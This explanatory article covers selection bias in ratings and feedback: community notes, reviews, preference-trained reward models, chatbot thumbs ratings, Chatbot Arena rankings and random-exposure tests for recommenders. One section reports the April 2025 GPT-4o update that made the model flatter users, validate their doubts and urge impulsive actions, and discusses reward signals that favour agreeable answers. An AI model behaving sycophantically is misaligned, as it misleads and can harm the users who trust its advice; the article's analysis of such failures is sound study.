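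The algorithm has to estimate all of these quantities from the ratings. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings, for which they knew the true values. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. They then simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes with a realistic pattern of ratings, in which raters gave fewer than 1% of the possible ratings. The algorithm failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes under every condition they tried.

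Results depended heavily on who rated what:

- When raters differed greatly in leniency, the algorithm failed to publish more than 80% of the helpful notes.
- When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of the published notes were unhelpful.
- When raters preferred to rate notes from their own side, both kinds of error increased. When they preferred notes from the other side, both decreased.
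- When about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they considered helpful, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes. X's code removes raters who often disagree with the final decision, but by this point the bad raters had shifted the decisions themselves.

Apart from the deliberate saboteurs, the simulated raters behaved largely as the algorithm assumes, so real raters could cause further errors. But the simulations can't show how often X makes these mistakes. X published only 8.3% of the notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours, though some of the unpublished notes were presumably poor.

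Leaving notes unpublished may also change who takes part. Volunteers whose notes never appear are less likely to keep contributing, and the share of authors still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024. The model can adjust for the leanings of people who rate, but it has no ratings from those who left.

### Checks to run on a set of ratings

**Response rate by group.** A group's response rate is the number of ratings its members gave divided by the number of members who could have given one. It can be calculated for any group that the platform can identify, and useful ones include early and late buyers, heavy and light users, and people who kept or returned the product. If 200 of a shop's 1,000 blender buyers return the blender and 2% of them review it, compared with 8% of those who keep it, the shop gets 4 reviews from people who returned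 it and 64 from people who kept it. The people who returned it are a fifth of the buyers but write only 6% of the reviews. Equal response rates would be reassuring but not conclusive, because opinions could still affect who responds within each group.

An analyst can compare prompted and unprompted ratings of the same item from the same period, so that differences in popularity don't distort the result. It is best to choose at random whom to prompt. The difference between the two groups' ratings then shows the effect of prompting, provided that the analyst also counts the people who were prompted but didn't answer. If the unprompted ratings fall while the prompted ones stay level, the product may have got worse, or the mix of volunteers may have changed.

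A repeated rating of the same item, as in the Yahoo study, tests whether people answer consistently. Comparing a person's early and later ratings of similar items tests whether their standards have changed. If a site's average falls from 4.5 to 4.0 while people who rated in both periods give much the same ratings as before, newcomers probably explain the fall. People who keep rating for years are unusual too, so this comparison doesn't describe everyone who rated once and left.

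Analysts can follow the ratings of something that can't have changed, such as an old film or a game that no longer receives updates. Any lasting movement must come from the raters, their expectations or how the platform asks. The same check works for votes on chatbots if one version of a model is kept fixed. Analysts can also follow ratings that a change in the platform should not have affected. After Steam launched its three-hour prompt, the positive share of reviews from the first two hours of play rose from 65% to 78%, although people wrote these reviews before the prompt would have appeared. Comparing all reviews before and after the launch, which shows a rise from 81% to 91%, would therefore mix the effect of the prompt with whatever else had changed.

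## Checking the votes and feedback used to train and rank language models

As with games on Steam, most people who use a chatbot give no feedback. A few click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, pick the better of two answers, or complain in their next message. Developers use these judgements to train and rank language models. If the people who judge, or the questions they ask, are unrepresentative, their judgements can change how a chatbot answers everyone else.

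### How a reward model learns from choices

The usual training method starts with a person who sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model and then trains the language model to write answers that get high scores from it. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give as:

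P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%.

Nobody observes the scores, so training adjusts them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each choice adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gives the chosen answer a lead of 2, the penalty is 0.13. If it gives that lead to the rejected answer, the penalty is 2.13, so confident mistakes move the scores most.

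The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 5 to both changes no prediction, so the scores can't show whether either answer was any good. The formula also leaves out who made each choice, and treats all the choices as if they came from one typical judge, although different people want different things.

### When a person's aim affects both the question and the verdict

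Chat services often collect choices from people judging answers to their own questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that a person's hidden aim or background can then act as a confounder, because it affects both what they ask and which answer they prefer. Their example is a medical expert who asks about niche topics, gets answers full of jargon, and likes the jargon.

Suppose doctors write 90% of the technical medical questions on a service and patients write the rest. Doctors choose the answer with more jargon 80% of the time, and patients do so 20% of the time. The reward model learns that people with technical questions choose jargon 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so it scores such answers about 1 point higher. A patient who asks a technical question will then get jargon, even though 80% of patients would prefer plain language. A held-out test won't reveal the problem,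 because doctors also wrote most of the held-out questions.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. In one part, raters judged the helpfulness of answers to ordinary requests. In the other, they judged the harmlessness of answers to prompts that tried to provoke bad behaviour. The original data contain no judgments of the harmlessness of answers to ordinary requests. Other researchers had already added synthetic judgments for the missing combinations, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could build six training sets. These ranged from one in which the type of prompt always matched the rater's aim, as in the original data, to one in which it matched half the time, so that the two were unrelated.

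They trained three kinds of reward model, all of which knew the rater's aim:

- The basic model took the aim as one more input alongside the text.
- The model with separate heads first converted the text into a numerical summary that was the same for both aims. One small network (a "head") then scored the summary for helpfulness and another scored it for harmlessness.
- The adversarial model added a network that tried to guess the rater's aim from the summary. Training minimised the error in predicting choices minus a multiple of the guesser's error, which pushed the summary to leave out clues about the type of prompt.

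When prompt type and aim always matched in training, all three models did well on new cases of the same kind. On mismatched cases, such as judging the harmlessness of an answer to an ordinary request, they all scored just under 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding mismatched cases to the training data helped every model. With those cases added, separate heads did clearly better than the basic design, and adversarial training improved accuracy further, especially when prompt type and aim were strongly linked.

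So better designs make better use of a few mismatched records but can't replace them when there are none, which means the overlap condition still applies. Adversarial training could also remove useful information about the type of prompt, which sometimes matters for good reasons. For instance, people want a summary to be more concise than a story.

The experimenters knew every rater's aim, which a chat service normally doesn't. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices or inferring their aims from earlier conversations. More simply, a developer who hires raters can have each group judge some of the other group's prompts.

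### Two good qualities that usually come together

A reward model can also learn the wrong preferences when every rater has the same aim. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each and quality scores from GPT-4. They created artificial preferences with a fixed rule that gave instruction-following three quarters of the weight and truthfulness one quarter. They trained the reward models on only the text and the resulting choices. They varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training data, then tested the models on new answers with the same correlation and on answers with a negative correlation.

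| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy with a negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

As the training correlation rose, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points on familiar data but by 6.7 points on the reversed data. If truthful answers nearly always follow instructions too, the choices give little evidence of which quality led to an answer being chosen. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so a developer who used it without checking would be in roughly the situation shown in the third column.

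Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as a shortage of informative cases. A very large dataset would contain enough exceptions to separate the two qualities, but creating exceptions is cheaper than collecting that much data. A developer could take an answer that follows its instructions, make one of its facts false, and ask raters to compare the two versions. A few hundred such pairs would also make a useful test set, because they show how a reward model behaves when the qualities conflict. That behavior matters once a language model is trained to raise the reward model's scores, because the language model may start writing kinds of answers that were rare in the data.

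### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are easier to collect than comparisons, since the user sees only one answer and clicks once. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's system prompt. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

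OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", which probably amplified the shift. This is an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed the thumbs signal and left the other changes in place.

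OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users.

Selection could explain the episode only if people who rate responses like agreement more than people who don't, which is plausible but unmeasured. OpenAI did not say who the raters are, what share of conversations get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or how the raters' tastes differ from those of other users. Unhappy users are often overrepresented in feedback of this kind, but that would make a model look worse than it is and wouldn't by itself favour flattery.

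Another, simpler explanation is that most people enjoy being agreed with in the moment. OpenAI's A/B tests measure usage patterns and side-by-side preferences as well as thumbs ratings. Usage data includes people who never rate a response, so the favourable results suggest that the new version appealed to them too. If that is right, even a perfectly representative sample of thumbs ratings would have rewarded flattery.

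A developer can check whether users in general prefer flattering answers, or only those who click unprompted, by asking a random sample of users to rate answers and comparing the two groups' ratings. If both groups prefer the flattering answer, the developer needs to ask a different question, such as whether the advice still seemed good a week later, or run a separate test for sycophancy. OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy before releases and to letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users interested in giving feedback, though those testers would again be volunteers.

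### Reweighting sparse feedback by topic

Even a company that only wants to know how often its chatbot gives a satisfactory answer can't simply average the thumbs. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system in which 34% of the feedback was positive, although an earlier version of their correction put the true share of good answers at 83%. Their method first groups conversations by topic, using software that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then estimates quality within each topic and averages the results according to how much people use each one:

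quality = Σ (topic's share of all conversations × positive share of its feedback), summed over topics

Suppose people use a chatbot for coding and medicine.

| | Share of use | Share of feedback | Positive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Medicine | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The raw score is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%. Weighting by use gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. The raw score is lower because people with medical questions are less satisfied and click far more often.

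The calculation assumes that, within a topic, people are equally likely to click whether the answer was good or bad, which is often false. If unhappy users are three times as likely to click as happy ones, each topic's true odds of a good answer are three times the odds in its feedback. For coding, the odds rise from 9:1 to 27:1, so 96% of answers were good. For medicine, they rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. The true score is then about 92%, so the reweighted score of 82% is still 10 points too low.

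Morandi and Viswanathan measured the size of this error in a simulation. They took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback and counted an answer as good if GPT-4 had given it at least 7 out of 10, which was true of 62.5% of them. The software found 18 topics but could not assign about half of the answers to any topic, and they left those answers out. They then simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, varying how much more likely unhappy users were to click. The table shows how many percentage points each estimate was from the true value.

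| Maximum ratio of unhappy to happy click rates | Raw feedback | Weighted by topic | Weighted by topic, with assumed click rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

Topic weights work almost perfectly when satisfaction doesn't affect clicking. When unhappy users are up to ten times as likely to click, the weights only reduce the error from 36 points to 26.

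More feedback of the same kind won't solve this problem. For each topic, the company has two counts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but three unknowns: the share of good answers, the click rate of happy users and the click rate of unhappy users. A good system whose unhappy users click more often than its happy ones can produce the same counts as a mediocre system whose users all click at the same rate.

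The last column of the table adds outside knowledge to settle this. It assumes that happy users click about 7% of the time and unhappy users about 2.5 times as often, with a wide margin around both figures. The estimates improved greatly, but the simulation favored the method because its happy users clicked between 2% and 12% of the time, and the assumed 7% is exactly the middle of that range. At the ratio of 10, the method's 95% interval ran from 38% to 72%, which reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to settle most product decisions.

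Morandi and Viswanathan suggest using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts on a company's dashboard to set the assumed click rates. Converting those counts into rates requires a guess at the share of good answers, which is what the company wants to find out. They argue that the guess matters little if the true share is between 30% and 70%, a range they consider wider than is reasonable for a commercial product. But in the deployed system they cite, an estimated 83% of answers were good. If that system received two thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, its unhappy users would be almost ten times as likely to click as its happy ones, while the suggested shortcut would make them only twice as likely.

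They also propose two tests of the assumption behind topic weights. One is to split the topics more finely and see whether the estimate changes. If it does, the original topics were too coarse, but the assumption may be false even if the estimate stays the same, because unhappy users could click more often in every subtopic.

The other, much stronger test is to have people judge a random sample of conversations, whether or not the user rated them, and compare the result with the weighted estimate. In the example with coding and medicine, a sample of 400 conversations would give about 92%, with a margin of roughly 3 points, which would show that the 82% is wrong. The sample should include enough conversations on each topic to show which topics the gap comes from. Between samples, the company can keep using thumbs ratings to watch for changes, as long as it checks from time to time that the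 gap has stayed the same.

### What a complaint adds

Although user feedback is lopsided, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give a reason not to replace it with another language model's judgments. They collected 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had written that something was wrong with an answer. They left out matters of personal taste, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later mentions wanting it vegan. Two models then revised each answer, once with the user's complaint and once without it.

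The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the complaint and in 89% with it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 26% and 53%. A third model judged whether each problem had been fixed, but it agreed only weakly with human checkers on these real conversations. The results are more reliable for answers into which the researchers had inserted an error, because the third model agreed well with human checkers on those. Complaints raised the larger model's success rate on these answers from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%.

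Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at the real cases in which the revision made with the user's complaint fixed the problem and the one made without it did not. A strong model used as a judge picked the corrected revision only 34% of the time when the larger model had written the revisions, and 54% when the smaller one had. Its choices seemed to favour improvements in style over corrections of substance. The judge also did worse on problems that a similar model could not fix unaided, which suggests that judge and writer have some of the same weaknesses. A developer who used such a judge to test the value of user feedback could wrongly conclude that the feedback had no value.

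These were written complaints, which contain much more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a smaller test on the inserted errors, the researchers told the models only that the answer was wrong, which is about as informative as a thumbs-down. The success rate rose by 3 points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one. So feedback from a few unrepresentative users is a poor measure of how often a chatbot fails, but it can still be good for finding particular failures.

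### Voters who became harder to please

Rankings of language models rely heavily on another group of volunteers. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors write a prompt and compare answers from two anonymous models. They vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad", and only then see the models' names. The site combines the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula, this time scoring each model rather than each answer. A model that leads another by 400 points has ten-to-one odds of beating it.

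*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from the site to investigate the common complaint that chatbots get worse after their release. It analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed, either because they were dated versions that companies promise to leave alone or because their weights are public and fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base of 17.1%. Among the 14 pairs with at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose for every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

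In product reviews, the average rating often falls because later buyers are less keen than early ones. Here the same people also became stricter.

| Comparison, always for the same pair of models | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) |
|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 |
| Easy English prompts with a single message | 1.30 |
| The same voter over time | 1.90 |
| The same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 |
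| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The last row shows that newcomers were stricter from the start, so practice on the site can't be the whole cause. Chen and colleagues think people's standards follow the best AI they have used. A model drawn from the site in August 2024 has an expected score of about 78% against one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period as at the beginning.

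The explanation fits, but the data can't prove it. The models' average quality rose in almost a straight line over time, so anything else that grew steadily would fit equally well. The records identify a network address, which several people may share, and contain labels for features such as language and difficulty but not the prompts themselves. Adjusting for those features barely changed the trend, but they explained only about 2% of the variation in votes. People may also have been asking harder questions in ways the labels miss.

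The choice between two answers was much steadier. From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share fell in the first months of the data, when there were few votes on a small set of early models, so the evidence for steady rankings applies mainly to 2024.

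The Bradley–Terry formula helps to explain the difference. It uses only the gap between two answers' scores, which stays the same if a voter's standards rise equally for both. But rising standards can change a verdict on whether an answer is acceptable. If a developer pools these verdicts over several years to train a model, the date becomes a confounder, because people judged older systems' answers by lower standards than newer systems' answers. Thumbs ratings also judge whether an answer is acceptable, so the same drift probably affects them, although the study didn't measure it.

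### Using unchanged models as a reference

A site can measure the drift by keeping some unchanged models in its rotation. Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of comparisons involving a company's model in January and 23% in June, while the share for pairs of unchanged models rises from 12% to 17%. Subtracting this 5-point drift from the company's 8-point rise leaves 3 points, which may mean that its own model has got worse.

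This subtraction works only if the drift is similar for all models. To test this, Chen and colleagues took eighteen unchanged models with many votes and estimated the drift for each one from pairs that didn't include it. Before the correction, "both are bad" votes on these models' pairs rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and seventeen of the eighteen models appeared to be getting significantly worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points. Three models still had a significant upward trend and one had a significant downward trend, so a small remaining trend in a single model's votes is weak evidence that the model changed. The drift was also about the same for weak, middling and strong pairs, so the reference models don't have to match the tested model in quality.

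Unchanged models still answer new questions every month, so a stricter reference would also keep the questions fixed by showing voters the same saved prompts and answers at different times. Chen and colleagues also recommend publishing the uncorrected figure next to the corrected one. If people now need more from a chatbot, their lower satisfaction is real, and a company should want to know that.

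### Picking the best of many entries

Steady votes can still produce a misleading ranking if companies choose which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million Chatbot Arena comparisons and found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model before releasing one. Meta had 27 on the site in March 2025, shortly before it launched Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of that year. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters models in the ranking.

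Every score depends partly on luck because it comes from a limited number of votes. A company that enters several versions and publishes only the highest score therefore selects partly for good luck. If all the versions are equally good and a score is typically off by 10 points, the higher of two scores will be about 6 points too high on average, the highest of ten about 15, and the highest of 27 about 20.

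Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of the paper. It notes that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company can exploit ordinary noise by publishing only its best result.

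The organisers have a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing, but their paper's results are inconsistent. It reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place and about 50 points from testing twenty in another. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions differ, which they chose arbitrarily. LMArena's own analysis estimates that luck adds around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point lead wins about 52% of comparisons. That lead is small, but it can change the order of closely ranked models.

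LMArena argues that any larger gain must come from a model that really is better, and that helping companies find their best model is a benefit. But the site can only identify the version that its voters like best. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry had been customised to appeal to human preferences. LMArena also said it would add the publicly available version.

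The two sides also disagree about whether private testing is fair. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs and concluded that only some companies knew they could run them. LMArena replies that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may enter as many versions as the site can handle.

A site can easily remove the part of the gain that comes from luck by using one set of votes to choose the version and a new set to score it, since good luck in the first set doesn't carry over. If it pools old and new votes instead, the advantage from luck shrinks gradually, halving once there are as many new votes as old ones. LMArena planned to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived, but only for companies that had tested more than ten versions at once.

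### Who gets the votes, and the prompts

The site also shows some models much more often than others. Singh and colleagues found that a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while a model from the small company Reka took part in at most 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

Showing some models more often than others makes their Bradley–Terry scores much more precise, but it doesn't necessarily bias the scores, because the formula accounts for the strength of each opponent. It also gives some companies more data than others, because a company that runs its own model can record the prompts that visitors send to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google received about 20% and 19% of all the data, respectively.

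Training on Chatbot Arena data can make a model much better at the kind of question people ask on the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in a model's final training from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They found limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and a language model as the judge, so the higher win rate doesn't show how much the model would gain among human voters.

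### Two votes out of 57,477

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that removing as few as two of the 57,477 votes (0.003%) in a public Chatbot Arena dataset changes which model ranks first. Without those two votes, two versions of GPT-4 swap places at the top.

Trying every combination of votes would take far too long, so the researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones, and recalculated the ranking exactly. In both of the votes they found, the second-placed model had lost to one ranked below 40th. Upsets like these matter more than other votes because a vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. If a model with a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent loses, the pull is 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a loss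 to an equal.

This is a worst case. The result means that the two leading models were practically tied and that nobody should have chosen between them based on their order. It doesn't mean that the whole ranking is arbitrary, because removing two votes at random would be very unlikely to hit these particular votes. Readers can often spot such ties by checking whether the margins of error overlap, though Huang and colleagues also found cases where a model with a clear lead by that standard lost it after a few removals.

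Other rankings were harder to overturn. For MT-bench, in which experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, the researchers had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. The quality of the questions and judges may explain this, but the gaps between the models also matter, because a small lead is easier to reverse.

### Whose questions decide the ranking

More votes would show which of two nearly tied models voters prefer, but only for the people who vote and the questions they ask. The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, mainly for French speakers. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report that the site had collected over 600,000 prompts but only about 250,000 votes by February 2026. Schools and universities use the site widely, and science, technology and education account for about 32% of its prompts. Termignon and colleagues warn that self-selection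 and the mix of prompts affect their ranking, and describe the positions as indicative.

The mix of question topics alone can determine which model ranks first. Suppose model A wins 60% of comparisons with model B on coding questions and 40% on writing questions. If 70% of the votes concern coding and 30% concern writing, A wins 54% overall. If those shares are reversed, A wins 46%.

A company choosing a model for its staff can calculate each model's win rate on each kind of question and weight it by how often the staff ask that kind, as in the example with coding and medicine. People who vote on a public website may want different answers even to the same questions, so the company should then have some of its staff compare the leading models, with the models' names hidden, on questions drawn at random from their own work.

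## Testing whether a model learned the subject or the selection

The strongest test of a model trained on platform data is to score it on cases that neither the platform nor its users picked. For example, a company can have its staff compare chatbots on questions drawn at random from their own work, so that the result doesn't depend on the voters and prompts of a public comparison site. Collecting random cases takes effort, so analysts also use easier tests that look for one suspected distortion at a time. These tests can reveal that a model learned the selection, but passing them is weaker evidence that it learned the subject.

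### Showing items at random

In a random-exposure test, the platform replaces one item on the page with a random one from its catalogue in a small, randomly chosen share of visits. The analyst keeps the records of these visits out of the training data and compares the clicks on the random items with the model's predictions. If the model predicts that people will click on 9% of the random items and they click on only 5%, it probably learned from items that the platform had shown to people likely to enjoy them.

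A standard formula gives the number of random displays the test needs:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected click rate, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Estimating a 5% click rate to within half a percentage point takes 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.000025, or about 7,300 displays. Estimating the rate separately for each of 38 categories takes about 277,000. Halving the margin quadruples the number required. The formula assumes that the displays are independent. If a few people account for most of them, the test needs more displays, because one person's clicks tend to resemble each other.

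Random items are usually less appealing than recommended ones, so testing a model on random displays usually loses clicks. In *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, Saito, Aihara and colleagues (2020) published records from ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest online fashion shop, which for seven days chose some displays at random and the rest with a learned rule. In the campaign covering all items, people clicked on 0.35% of the random displays and 0.50% of the others. About 1.4 million displays were random, a tenth of the total, so the shop lost roughly 2,100 clicks, or 3% of what it would otherwise have had. A smaller test of about 109,000 random displays would have been enough to estimate the 0.35% rate to within a tenth of its value, and would have lost around 160 clicks.

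*ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the video app Kuaishou continuously inserts random videos at random positions, which make up a negligible share of what people see. In a live test on a tenth of the app's traffic, a model that also learned from these showings raised the number of daily users by 0.069%, with no clear change in viewing time. The test measured the benefit of the new model but not any harm from showing random videos.

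### How the results can differ

The ConAlign paper also compares several models on public Kuaishou records. Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a video the user clicked above one the user didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. On ordinary records, a standard recommender scored 0.611, ahead of two models designed to reduce the effects of selection, which scored 0.605 and 0.601. On videos shown at random, the standard model fell to 0.562, while the other two scored 0.601 and 0.596. A company that ran only the ordinary test would have chosen the worst of the three models for random videos. The other two models had some random showings in their training data, which may explain part of the reversal.

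A platform may still need the ordinary test. Kang, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *BPL*, argue that the ordinary test measures how well a model predicts what users will do next, which affects revenue directly. The random test, they say, covers a wider range of items and matters more for long-term satisfaction. They found that a recent method for reducing selection effects beat standard training on the random test but did much worse on the ordinary one.

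A good score on random items does not show how good the model's own recommendations are, because the test includes so few of them. In a pool of 7,583 videos, a random video has about a 1 in 758 chance of being among a given user's ten best matches, so a test with 7,300 random showings would contain only about ten of these matches. To find out how people respond to the model's top choices, the platform has to show those choices to some users in an A/B test.

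A platform can also use random showings to measure the distortion and subtract it. In their comparison of Kuaishou's video categories, Zhang and colleagues calculated the gap between recommended and random viewing in each category over nine days, then subtracted those gaps from the recommended viewing of the next eight days. This cut the average error from 18.5 percentage points to 2.5, while subtracting one overall gap from every category left an error of 5.3 points. The test covered only those eight days, so a platform that relies on such gaps should keep measuring them.

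### What public random-exposure data cover

Researchers without a platform of their own can use public data. Three of the larger datasets differ in what they can test.

| Dataset | Contents | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| KuaiRand | 1,186,059 random showings of 7,583 videos to 27,285 Kuaishou users | Leaves out people who saw few random videos |
| KuaiRec | Reactions of 1,411 Kuaishou users to nearly all of 3,327 videos | The makers chose users and videos that already overlapped heavily |
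| Open Bandit | Random and learned displays of fashion items at ZOZOTOWN, with their probabilities | Only 80 items and no user identities |

*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) began with more than 200,000 users and kept those who had seen at least ten random videos. Every list of recommendations had the same chance of containing a random video, so people who used the app often were more likely to qualify. The dataset therefore describes fairly heavy users.

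Its "click" column also has two meanings. On one screen, a click means that a person tapped a thumbnail, but on another, where videos start automatically, it means that the person watched for more than seven seconds or to the end of a shorter video. The choice of outcome can change the result of a test. When Zhang and colleagues compared how video categories ranked in recommended and random showings, the rank correlation was 0.78 for the share of each video watched but only 0.44 for clicks.

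KuaiRec has almost no blanks, but selection still affected which users and videos are in it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRec*, looked for a group of users who had already watched most of a group of videos, then spent 15 days showing them the rest. They acknowledge that this favours popular videos. They compared the chosen users and videos with the whole platform on six features each and found no significant differences. The features included a user's age and a video's type of background music, but none measured popularity or how much a person used the app.

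A test on KuaiRec must also leave out videos that the users were not shown, because there would be no way to judge whether recommending them was good. *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) therefore ranks only the 3,327 videos in the nearly complete table.

Open Bandit includes the probability of each display, which the published KuaiRand data omits. But Open Bandit has no user identities, so it can't be used to test a model that learns each person's taste from that person's history. Yahoo's ratings of randomly chosen songs identify the listeners, but there are only ten ratings per person.

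### Cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer

An analyst who suspects a particular shortcut can test for it without random displays by scoring the model separately on cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Suppose two models predict which of two answers readers will find more helpful, and the longer answer wins in 80% of the recorded pairs. The models could get the same held-out score in very different ways.

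| | Accuracy where the longer answer won | Accuracy where the shorter answer won | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 30% | 82% |
| Model B | 84% | 74% | 82% |

When the shorter answer is better, Model A still usually picks the longer one, so it does worse than a coin toss. If readers start to see mostly such pairs, Model A's accuracy will drop towards 30%, while Model B's would drop far less.

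Errors in the records can make a model score lower on this test than it should. Suppose the longer answer is truly better in 80% of pairs, but one recorded verdict in twenty is wrong at random. Of every 100 pairs, the shorter answer wins 23 in the records, and 4 of those verdicts are mistakes. A perfect model would score only 83% on these 23 pairs, compared with 99% on the others. The analyst should have people judge the pairs won by the shorter answer again before attributing a low score to the model.

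If the data contain too few reversed cases, the analyst can create some, for example by shortening good answers without removing anything useful. The UltraFeedback experiment described above applied the same test to two good qualities that usually come together. A model that passes may still depend on a shortcut nobody thought of. Model B, for instance, may ignore length but favour answers with bullet points, and this table would not show it.

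### A model that never sees the content

A nuisance-only baseline can show how much of a test score a model could achieve without learning the subject. The analyst trains a simple model on features such as popularity, page position, date and user identity, with no information about the content, and scores it on the same test as the full model.

Suppose guessing gets 50% of cases right, the nuisance-only model 71% and the full model 74%. The full model beats guessing by 24 points, but the nuisance features alone are enough to gain 21 of them, so the full model's score is weak evidence that it learned much about content. The full model may still use content, since two models can reach similar scores in different ways. To find out more, the analyst can train a third model on content alone, or test the full model on pairs of items with the same popularity, position and date.

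Gao and colleagues, who built KuaiRec, showed that such a baseline's performance can depend strongly on the choice of test cases. They tested eight recommenders on samples containing between 10% and 90% of their nearly complete table. One recommender suggested only the most popular videos. When popular videos were more likely to be sampled, it did well on small samples and worse on larger ones, which included more of the less popular videos. A developer who saw only the small samples could have mistaken it for a good model.

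Another KuaiRec result is harder to interpret. Parajuli and colleagues included a baseline that uses only the average for each user and each video. A user's average shifts all of that user's predictions equally, so the baseline ranks the videos in the same order for everyone. On a test of which videos people watched at least twice, it came third with a score of 0.654, where a perfect ranking scores 1. The best of the 123 model configurations scored 0.672, so personalisation added very little on this test.

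The video averages may have done well because some videos are better than others. They may also reflect length, since a short video is easier to watch twice. Parajuli and colleagues did not separate these explanations, but an analyst could by adding a baseline that uses only each video's length. On an ordinary held-out test, the same user-and-video averages scored about zero, so a baseline's score on one test is a poor guide to its score on another.

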